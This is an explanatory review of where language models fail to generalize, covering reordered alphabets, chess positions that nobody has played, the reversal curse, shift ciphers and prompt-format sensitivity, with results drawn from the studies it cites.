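Counting clearly explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it. In a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked their models which letter came just before or after another in the new alphabet, and the models were usually right. Many of the simplest puzzles require little more than that. Lewis and Mitchell also found a similar failure in puzzles that involve no counting, where the solver works out the pattern in a grid of numbers and fills in the blank. With the blank in its usual place, the bottom-right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of the puzzles and people solved 72%. When the blank could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48%, while people scored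 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test grid. Perhaps it did better with the last cell because language models first learn to fill in the end of a text, though the experiment did not test this.

Lewis and Mitchell tried only short prompts that asked for an immediate answer, so their results show what the GPT models did by default, while Webb and colleagues show what GPT-4 could do with a suitable tool. Both findings can be true, but together they make a track record harder to rely on, because GPT-4's reliability with a reordered alphabet depended on whether it could run code, a setting with no obvious connection to analogies. The cause of the failures also matters in practice. If GPT-4's weakness was counting, users should have expected trouble with any task that involved positions in a list, whether or not it looked like a puzzle.

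### Changed rules and newer models

The GPT-4 versions in these tests date from 2023 or early 2024. There seems to be no published rerun of the 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* on a leading reasoning model, so nobody knows how much of the original gap remains. Base 9 is probably no longer much of an obstacle, at least for a model that can run code, since a line or two of Python will do the sum. Small reasoning models can also write out the method. In sample answers from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), they add 66 and 50 in base 7 by noting that 6 + 5 is 11, which makes one group of seven with 4 left over. These samples are too few to show how often such models get the right answer.

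Related tests suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered the facts in database tables and asked the same questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did equally well on both when the question required looking up a single cell. When questions required more reasoning, such as combining tables, its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered tables than on the originals, and on the hardest level it was 19 points lower. The model could read an unexpected fact correctly but was less reliable when it had to reason from it.

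Small models trained with rewards for correct answers lose more accuracy. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two of them problems whose premises contradict what is normally true. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36%. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and counted how often models gave the answer that would have been right under the normal rules, like answering 89 to a problem in base 9, which has no digit 9. Models kept making this mistake even after seeing examples of the new rules, and the weaker ones made it most often.

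These studies all test models on a new rule that conflicts with a familiar one. A model may therefore fail because it falls back on the familiar rule, even if it could otherwise follow the new one. Chess allows a different test, in which the rules stay the same and only the positions become less familiar.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess games all start from the same position, so the first few moves lead to positions that players have reached thousands of times and written about at length. Later positions are often new. This gives researchers a rough way to judge what a model has seen before, even when its developer keeps the training data secret. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used it to build three sets of 500 positions:

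- Well-known positions, each of which had occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong players' games.
- Near-familiar positions, which the researchers produced by playing ten random legal moves for each side. None was in the database, but they still resembled the early part of a game.
- Artificial positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most would be extremely unlikely or impossible in a real game.

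The researchers described each position in a standard line of text and asked for the best move. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which have no reasoning setting, and GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 only at their lowest reasoning settings. None of the models could use tools. The table shows what percentage of their moves were illegal.

| Model and setting | Well-known | Near-familiar | Artificial |
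|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

(Models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use the one that lists the starting and target squares, and the other rows use standard chess notation, so small differences between the two groups mean little.)

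The quality of the moves fell too. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. A chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player, evaluated each position before and after the model's move:

loss = evaluation before − evaluation after

The loss ranges from 0 to 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. Gemini lost an average of 14 centipawns per move in well-known positions, 207 in near-familiar ones and 729 in artificial ones. Even when the researchers left out illegal moves, the GPT models with little or no reasoning played no better in artificial positions than someone choosing legal moves at random.

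Gemini made a single illegal move in several hundred openings, but in artificial positions, where the same rules apply, it broke them about half the time. Someone who had watched only the openings would reasonably conclude that it had learned the rules.

### How much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity?

Weaker moves in strange positions are not surprising, since human experts also depend on recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces. The researchers also had no human players to compare with. They put more weight on the illegal moves, because a player who knows the rules should be able to apply them anywhere, even if more slowly. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards that used letters instead of the usual piece symbols. People made errors less than 1% of the time, even though the letters slowed them down. However, the experiment only changed how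 the pieces looked and didn't change how they were arranged.

The artificial positions also made illegal moves more likely because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of well-known positions and 3.4% of near-familiar ones. The ordinary rules of chess require a player in check to deal with the threat at once, which rarely matters in openings but makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on the artificial boards, depending on the model.

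Even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on near-familiar boards to 51.7% on artificial ones, and other models' rates rose too, so check doesn't explain the whole increase. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's answers, which cut off 40% of its responses to artificial positions, and they counted a cut-off response without a legal move as illegal. Excluding the cut-off responses lowers its rate on those positions from 72% to 54.3%.

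The models also had to reconstruct the board from a line of text. Many people would make illegal moves if they had to play from text alone. The text for an artificial position is also unusual, so it may be harder for a model to read. Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of presenting the positions, so part of the fall could come from misreading the board rather than misapplying the rules.

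Reasoning greatly reduced the problem. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in near-familiar positions, and its rate of illegal moves in artificial ones fell from 65% to 12.4%. Its average loss across all positions fell by 72%. The researchers are more cautious about this improvement because the relative gap between artificial and well-known positions widened. The loss in artificial positions was about 16 times that in well-known ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized.

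That seems too pessimistic. The ratio grew mostly because GPT-5's losses in well-known positions shrank to only about 12 centipawns per move. In artificial positions its average loss fell by 65%, which is hard to attribute to recall because the positions were almost certainly new to it. It still lost about 300 centipawns per move in those positions, roughly the value of a bishop, which is enough to lose most games between strong players. It also played them worse than well-known positions despite using five times as much text.

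Without much reasoning, newer models improved mainly on familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in well-known opening positions, 11% in near-familiar ones and 6% in artificial ones. A user who saw only the openings would have greatly overestimated the progress.

Pleiss and colleagues could only estimate what their models had seen in training. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, avoided this problem by training small chess models from scratch. One was trained on about 13 million puzzle positions and another on about 55,000 positions from games between chess engines. On a set of new checkmate puzzles, the first made legal moves 98.5% of the time and the second 28.3%. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions in the training data. But the first model also had over 200 times as many positions, so the amount of data could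 explain some or all of the gap.

### Working out what happened earlier in a game

A chess task can also become unfamiliar because the question changes. Players normally choose the next move, but in retrograde analysis they work out which moves must have led to a given position. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave 12 such problems to GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting, twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. For seven of them, the model had to construct a complete game that reached the position in an exact number of moves. For the other five, it had to find the last move or moves, in some cases as many as 40.

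Although it has contributed to research on the gaps between prime numbers, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 with code. These figures do not estimate how often it fails at this kind of problem, because Pricope chose ten of the 12 problems using results already observed. Pricope had first run the model twice on each of 58 problems from a specialist magazine, and it failed at least once on 47 of them. The count of 22 includes failures from this screening.

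The screening results give a fairer estimate. If the model failed once or twice on each of the 47 problems, it failed 47 to 94 of 116 attempts, or 41% to 81%. Selection also distorts the comparison between the two conditions. Some of the failures that got a problem chosen were probably bad luck, so the later attempts with code would likely go better even if code made no difference.

Composers also design these problems to be difficult, and Pricope did not test people on them, so they are weak evidence that the model fails at things people find easy. Its individual mistakes are more informative, because some involve simple points. One problem asked for a game of exactly 45 single moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. The model found a game of 47 and argued that nothing shorter was possible, because a pawn blocked the bishop's path. In the actual solution, the bishop passes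 through the pawn's square before the pawn gets there. In another problem, the model rejected the correct history because a king would have started its turn under attack. The rules allow that, as long as the king is safe at the end of the turn.

With code, the model found the right final moves in four of eight attempts at problems with a single correct ending, but gave a complete proof in only one of them. Pricope suspects that the model had seen few worked explanations, since online archives of these puzzles often print the solution without the reasoning. This is a guess about the training data, and Pricope proposes to test it by training one copy of a model on bare solutions and another on full explanations of the same problems, then comparing them on newly composed problems.

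## The reversal curse and shift ciphers

Pricope could only guess how GPT-6 Astra's training had led to its mistakes. Researchers have explained much more about how training causes two older weaknesses. The first is that a model can often recall a fact in one direction but not the other. The second involves shift ciphers, simple codes in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People see each of these as a single task, but a model that learns by predicting the next word can master one version and not another.

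### Facts learned in one direction only

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". This failure is called the reversal curse.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, so that the facts would not already be in the models' training data. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they trained the finished model further to predict the next word in a small set of new sentences. The name always came before the description for 30 of the people, and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the researchers then asked about it in new ones.

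| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(Answers had to match exactly, which is easier with a name than with a whole description. That partly explains why 50% is so much lower than 96.7%.)

A model that scores zero may still have learned something, so the researchers also gave each model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and to a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference across 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, so as far as they could measure, training on one order had taught the models nothing about the other.

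The researchers tried to eliminate the effect by changing the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama models and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. They also added a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, in case the models could learn from them that facts are reversible. None of these changes helped. The effect also appeared with instructions. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "answer this question with this answer" followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. When the training sentences put the answer before the question, the models did so less than 7% of the time, probably by chance.

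In the best-known experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name.

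The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap, because GPT-4 was asked to name the child only for pairs where it had already named the parent correctly. On those pairs, it scored 100% at naming the parent and 33% at naming the child. Selecting pairs this way also exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a model that named a parent correctly by luck would probably miss the reverse question. But the Llama-1 models, whose answers weren't used to select the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

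Berglund and colleagues treat the celebrity result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. They guess that many texts mention Tom Cruise and then his mother, while few mention her first. The experiment on invented people is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled every sentence about them.

### Why learning "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

Suppose the training sentence is "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". Call the name A and the title B. The part of the training that teaches the fact reduces this quantity, known as the loss:

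loss = −log P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the probability the model assigns to the title after reading the name. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

1. The model reads "Uriah Hawthorne composed" and assigns the title a very low probability, so the loss is high.
2. The training program adjusts the weights to make the title more probable after the name.
3. A later question, "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", supplies the title and needs the name. The answer depends on P(A | B), which appears nowhere in the loss, so the program had no reason to raise it.

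The laws of probability also don't require the two word orders to become more likely together. "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact, but they are different strings to a system that predicts words. How often a name follows a title depends on how many texts put the title first, and those are not the texts that put the name first.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that stores its knowledge in a square grid of numbers. One block of the grid links names to descriptions, and another links descriptions to names. Training only on sentences that begin with the name fills the first block and leaves the other at exactly zero. Given a description, the model then scores the right name no higher than any wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

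This explains why models don't reverse facts automatically, but a model could still have learned to do it. People often state a fact both ways round, so if "A is B" appears in one text, "B is A" is more likely to appear in others. A model that generalized better would learn this pattern, and training it on one statement would raise the probability of both. Berglund and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure to learn the pattern.

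"The Reversal Curse" also cites evidence that the problem isn't limited to fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on artificial data and found a complete failure to reverse facts. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output, and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more effect than examples in the opposite order. Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit a single fact inside a model, but the edit changed the fact in only one direction.

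### Facts in the prompt

The difficulty largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a user writes "A is B" and then asks about B, GPT-4 easily answers "A". The model can find the name next to the description in the earlier sentence, so it doesn't need a stored link from B to A. It can evidently make the inference, but it doesn't do so during training and store the result.

The smallest models can fail even here. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave models a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and tested whether they could complete the reverse relation. Models about the size of GPT-2 (2019) tended to rank a wrong name above the right one, while the larger Mistral model mostly avoided this error.

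People who judge a model by its track record can easily miss the difference between reading a fact in the prompt and recalling it from memory. A lawyer might paste in a contract, ask who represents each company and which company each person represents, and get perfect answers. Those answers would be weak evidence that the model could answer both kinds of question from memory. A chatbot that searches the web may avoid the problem, because the search result puts the fact in the prompt.

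### Remedies

If models fail because the training text gives a fact in only one order, the obvious remedy is to supply the other. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed. They kept chosen phrases such as names intact, so that "Uriah Hawthorne" did not become "Hawthorne Uriah". With the same total computation as ordinary training, these models did far better on reversal questions. According to the paper, more data alone will not solve the problem, because a few facts appear in an enormous number of texts and most appear in very few, so even trillions of words will contain many facts in one order only.

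Another remedy is to stop training models strictly from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A new fine-tuning method that let Llama use words on both sides of a gap raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words from the words around them, are also less prone to the curse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) proposes an explanation.

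That paper also warns that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". If Daphne is a film director, it doesn't follow that any given film director is Daphne, and a model that reversed every sentence it read would learn many falsehoods. The fair test is whether the model can reverse a relation that has an inverse, such as parent and child.

The remedies may also achieve less than their scores suggest. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two kinds of gap-filling training on four sets of reversal questions. Both helped, but only when training made the model predict the item that the reverse question would later ask for. The researchers found little sign in the models' internal states of a single stored fact that could be read in either direction, and the two directions looked like separate entries. Such a model seems to have two pieces of knowledge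 and might learn or lose one without the other, but someone who sees it answer in both directions will naturally assume that it has only one.

### Is human memory any different?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people, too, recall lists better forwards than backwards, and few people can recite the alphabet from Z to A at normal speed. Berglund and colleagues make this comparison, but say they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models, which were no better than chance.

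The reply is fair, although most of the human evidence concerns sequences, which have a natural direction that a fact about a composer lacks. The celebrity test is also less damning than it seems, because many people who have heard Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name once would fail to place it a year later. But a person who had just named her as Tom Cruise's mother could easily say who her son was. People therefore expect anyone who can answer one question to be able to answer the other, and an examiner who had heard a correct answer to one would be unlikely to ask the other.

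### One word in two codes

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The reader decodes the message by shifting the letters back. The word "stay" becomes "fgnl" with a shift of 13 and "efmk" with a shift of 12.

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with a shift of 13 | f | g | n | l |
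| Coded with a shift of 12 | e | f | m | k |
| Decoded | s | t | a | y |

Decoding the "f" in the top row means counting back 13 places: e, d, c, b, a, then z, y, x, w, v, u, t, s. Decoding the "e" below it means counting back 12 places, which also gives "s". The method is the same, with slightly less counting for the shift of 12, so a person who could decode one would expect to manage the other.

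In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt included the size of the shift and an example.

| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | about 50% |
| Any other | less than 3% |

Human difficulty would not predict that GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. The three shifts it could handle, 1, 3 and 13, are the most common in a large sample of web text that the researchers analyzed. People use a shift of 1 to explain the idea and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar did. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding puzzle solutions and plot twists, and it appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. Frequency doesn't match performance perfectly, since 13 is by far the most common of the three but GPT-4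 did worst at it. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not released, may contain a different mix of documents from the sample.

Trouble identifying letters wouldn't explain why GPT-4 decodes some shifts better than others, because it would affect all shifts about equally. The tokens that language models read are often longer than a letter, but McCoy and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of this objection, that GPT-4 can't tell which letters a token contains. They asked it to spell 1,000 words, and it got 99.9% of them right.

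### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy and colleagues had predicted the pattern before testing it. They reasoned that a model trained mainly to predict text, as GPT-4 was, would do better at tasks that are common in that text, even when a rarer version is no harder. Wu and colleagues had reached similar conclusions by testing counterfactual variants of standard tasks, such as addition in base 9, but a performance gap can also appear when neither version is standard. GPT-4's scores on three other pairs of tasks show the effect.

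| Task | Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | Use the first letter of each | 76% | Use the second letter of each | 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many worked examples. People also find reverse alphabetical order harder, which could also explain the gap in the last pair. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 sort numbers, where both orders are common in web text. It got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not a problem in itself.

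They also predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was itself a likely piece of text. This is stranger, because a cipher has exactly one correct answer, however odd it sounds. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded text fits a proposed answer under the cipher. For a perfect decoder it is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how likely each answer is as a piece of English. But a model that has learned the cipher only roughly will find that several answers fit more or less well. The last factor then decides between them, and the most ordinary sentence wins. (The model need not carry out this calculation. It only has to behave like a system that does.)

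To test this, McCoy and colleagues encoded three sets of sentences with a shift of 13. The first set came from news articles. In the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and in the third they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones. The effect also appeared outside ciphers. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a normal sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

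GPT-4's mistakes fit the theory even better than its scores do. The researchers changed one word in a normal sentence to a similar but unlikely one, such as "of their own" to "of their owl". GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", "otters" as "others" and "beige" as "big". Across these sentences, it gave the more natural wrong word more often than the right one.

With rare shifts, the coded text hardly constrained the answer. A sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper, coded with a shift of 10, came out as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Even someone who didn't know the right answer could tell this was wrong. Putting "own" in place of "owl" is much harder to catch, because the error makes the sentence look more correct.

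### Writing out the steps

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked GPT-4 for an immediate answer. They were comparing easy cases with hard ones, not measuring its best performance. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, and its average accuracy across all the shifts rose from near zero to 32%.

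With the steps written out, GPT-4's errors became a little more like a person's. It generally made more mistakes with larger shifts, which take more counting, but improved from 20 to 25. A shift of 25 is the same as moving one place the other way, and GPT-4 seems to have used that shortcut. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which on this account should have been the hardest because it is equally far in both directions. Accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 26% to 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues found similar patterns in Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. They conclude that the models did reason, but unreliably and with help from memory.

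GPT-4 scored almost perfectly when given the same puzzle in numbers and had to add and subtract instead of moving along the alphabet. It could therefore do everything the method required, yet it failed when the method involved letters.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, shows a similar split. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked it to decode 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words at each shift. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the real texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, the scores were 68% and 32%. Giving it 50 worked examples barely helped, although 16 had been enough to fix GPT-4's addition in base 9. When they asked GPT-4o to write a decoding program, every program it wrote ran and gave the right result, but the answers it gave alongside those programs, without running them, were often wrong.

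Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorization, but their tests of reasoning models suggest that whether the answer reads as English also matters. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often decoded nonsense text correctly, flagged the result in its written reasoning as not being English, and ran out of space before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese reasoning model, flagged the same problem in the one decoding example they tried, but still gave the right answer. A person might be suspicious too, because a code usually hides something meaningful, but here the correct answer was nonsense.

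### OpenAI's o1

A model trained to reason might not have these weaknesses, since next-word prediction is only part of its training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. When asked to form a word from the second letters of other words, it was 99.9% accurate, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

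Answer probability still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1 was right 92% of the time when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but the researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal it. The gap returned when they made the tests harder. o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 on ordinary sentences, but better with 13 on less probable ones. It was also better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse once all the words in a list began with "i".

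The amount of reasoning followed the same pattern. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed its length, and o1 wrote far more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was nearly identical. It could make up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer, at least when the answer was an ordinary sentence.

This made the frontier harder to find by trial and error. A user who tried a shift of 12 on GPT-4 would have seen it fail at once, but one who tried both shifts on o1 with ordinary sentences would have seen no difference, and could reasonably have concluded that o1 had mastered the cipher. The remaining weakness showed up only on unusual text, which a casual test is likely to leave out.

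### Napoleon's cipher

By 2026, people were using AI to solve codes far harder than these. In October, The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, described how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve an 1809 military message in about six hours. Nobody had fully read the message, a briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, for 217 years. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. GPT-6 Astra transcribed the marks and broke the code, which would normally take two specialists.

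GPT-4 failed with 22 of the 25 shifts even though McCoy and colleagues always told it the size of the shift. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the system itself. The result shows that the best models can now do long, careful work on codes, and anyone who still judged them by GPT-4's scores would badly underestimate them.

It is a poor test of the old weakness, however, because a solved letter reads as sensible French. A preference for probable text helps the solver, since a guess that produces fluent sentences is more likely to be right. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier comments on a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. He writes that such problems suit AI because it is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. A reader replied with a link to a purported refutation of the solution. The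 cipher was only two lines long, which makes a wrong but readable solution harder to detect.

If the old weakness survives in current models, it is more likely to affect details than whole messages. A general's letter contains village names, troop numbers and odd spellings, and it is hard to tell from context whether a decoder has got these right. A model biased toward likely words might turn an obscure village into a famous town without making the letter any less readable. Testing for this would require coded texts with known but improbable contents, and the news stories don't describe any such test. They also cover successes, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. The weakness hardly matters any more for a plain shift cipher, since a model that can run its own code only has to write a short program of the kind GPT-4o already got right.

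### Watching a gap form

McCoy and colleagues had to use a public sample of the web to estimate what was in GPT-4's training data. Bhatia knew what his small 15-puzzle model was trained on, because he generated every example himself. The model's vocabulary has 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means the puzzle is solved. Each example lists the 16 squares of the starting board, then the tiles to move, in order, and ends with the full stop. A conventional algorithm supplied the solutions.

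Before training, the model chose moves at random, and most of them were physically impossible. Afterwards it solved nearly every scrambled board, almost always with exactly the moves the teacher would have made. The puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorized the solutions, and by any ordinary standard it had learned to solve the puzzle.

Yet the model failed on boards that were almost finished. Bhatia points out that human learners manage the easy boards before the hard ones. The model even failed on a board that was already solved, where it should have written a full stop immediately but started moving tiles instead.

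The model's training data included the easiest boards many times, since each of the million solutions passed through a position one move from the end, followed by the correct move and the full stop. But that position almost always came after a long list of earlier moves, rather than at the start of a sentence. To a person, a board that needs one more move is the same puzzle however it got there. The model had learned what to do at the end of a long solution, but this didn't carry over to the same board at the beginning, much as GPT-3 could produce Uriah Hawthorne's name only when the words came in the order it had learned.

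## Changes of wording, format and numbers

Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's answers when the wording or format of a prompt changes but the task stays the same. A user can see that base 9 differs from base 10, and may notice that a question about Tom Cruise's mother is not quite the same as one about her son, but few people would expect a missing colon, an added "please" or a new name in a maths problem to matter. People assume that a model that has answered a question correctly will give the same answer when the question is reworded, so the more sensitive a model is, the less useful its track record is.

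### A missing colon

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested six models on 53 tasks, such as sorting short passages by the kind of stereotype they contain. Each prompt had an instruction, at least one worked example and a new item. The researchers kept the words the same and changed only the layout: the separator after a label such as "Passage", the capital letters, the spaces and line breaks between fields, and the numbering of options. They used only layouts that a person might plausibly choose. For each task they then calculated

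spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The larger LLaMA-2-70B, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.2.

These maximums are extreme by design, since the gap between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more of them. A typical small change did much less. When Sclar and colleagues altered one feature at a time, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% to 24% of cases, depending on how they scored the answers. But in the stereotype task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four categories would have scored about 25%, so the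 version with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

Users could not easily learn which formats to avoid, because a format that worked well with one model often did not work well with another. Improving a prompt one small step at a time didn't work either, because the effect of one change did not help predict the effect of the next.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

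The LLaMA results above come from a method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers and treats the most probable one as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would actually write. If a prompt makes a model likely to begin with "The answer is", all the permitted answers will have low probabilities at that point, and the most probable of them may not be the answer the model would have given.

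Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that conventional scoring methods cause much of the reported sensitivity to changes in the prompt. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the responses with each benchmark's conventional method and also with a language model, which judged whether each response was right, given the question and the correct answer.

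On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also made the models' ranking much more stable. But on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the conventional scores were about as stable as the judge's.

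Judges are language models too, so the wording of their instructions could affect the result. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores when they replaced one judge with another, and human graders mostly agreed with the judge, but the team did not report rewording the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 such rewordings and found no feature of the wording that consistently improved agreement.

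A more serious problem is that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share rose to 48%. Hua and colleagues take the consistency of the answers as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is true of the average score but not of the questions where the result changed.

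Their study doesn't establish how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring, because they tested newer models with different prompts. It does show that a large spread under conventional scoring is weak evidence about what a user would see in a chat window.

### Different prompts and repeated runs

When a reworded prompt gets a different answer, the cause may be chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. This table uses invented numbers, and in both rows the model is right 60% of the time overall.

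| | Correct with prompt A | Correct with prompt B | Chance that one run of each disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording has no effect | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 48% |
| Wording has a large effect | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 66% |

A researcher who ran each prompt once would often see the answers disagree in either row. They would have to run each prompt repeatedly to see that prompt B is no worse than prompt A in the top row but much worse in the bottom row.

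In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 GPQA questions 100 times with each of four prompts. The answers varied even though the models' randomness was set to zero. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right most of the time on about 47% of the questions, and right all 100 times on only about 30%. They note that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison is too harsh, since someone guessing among four options would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

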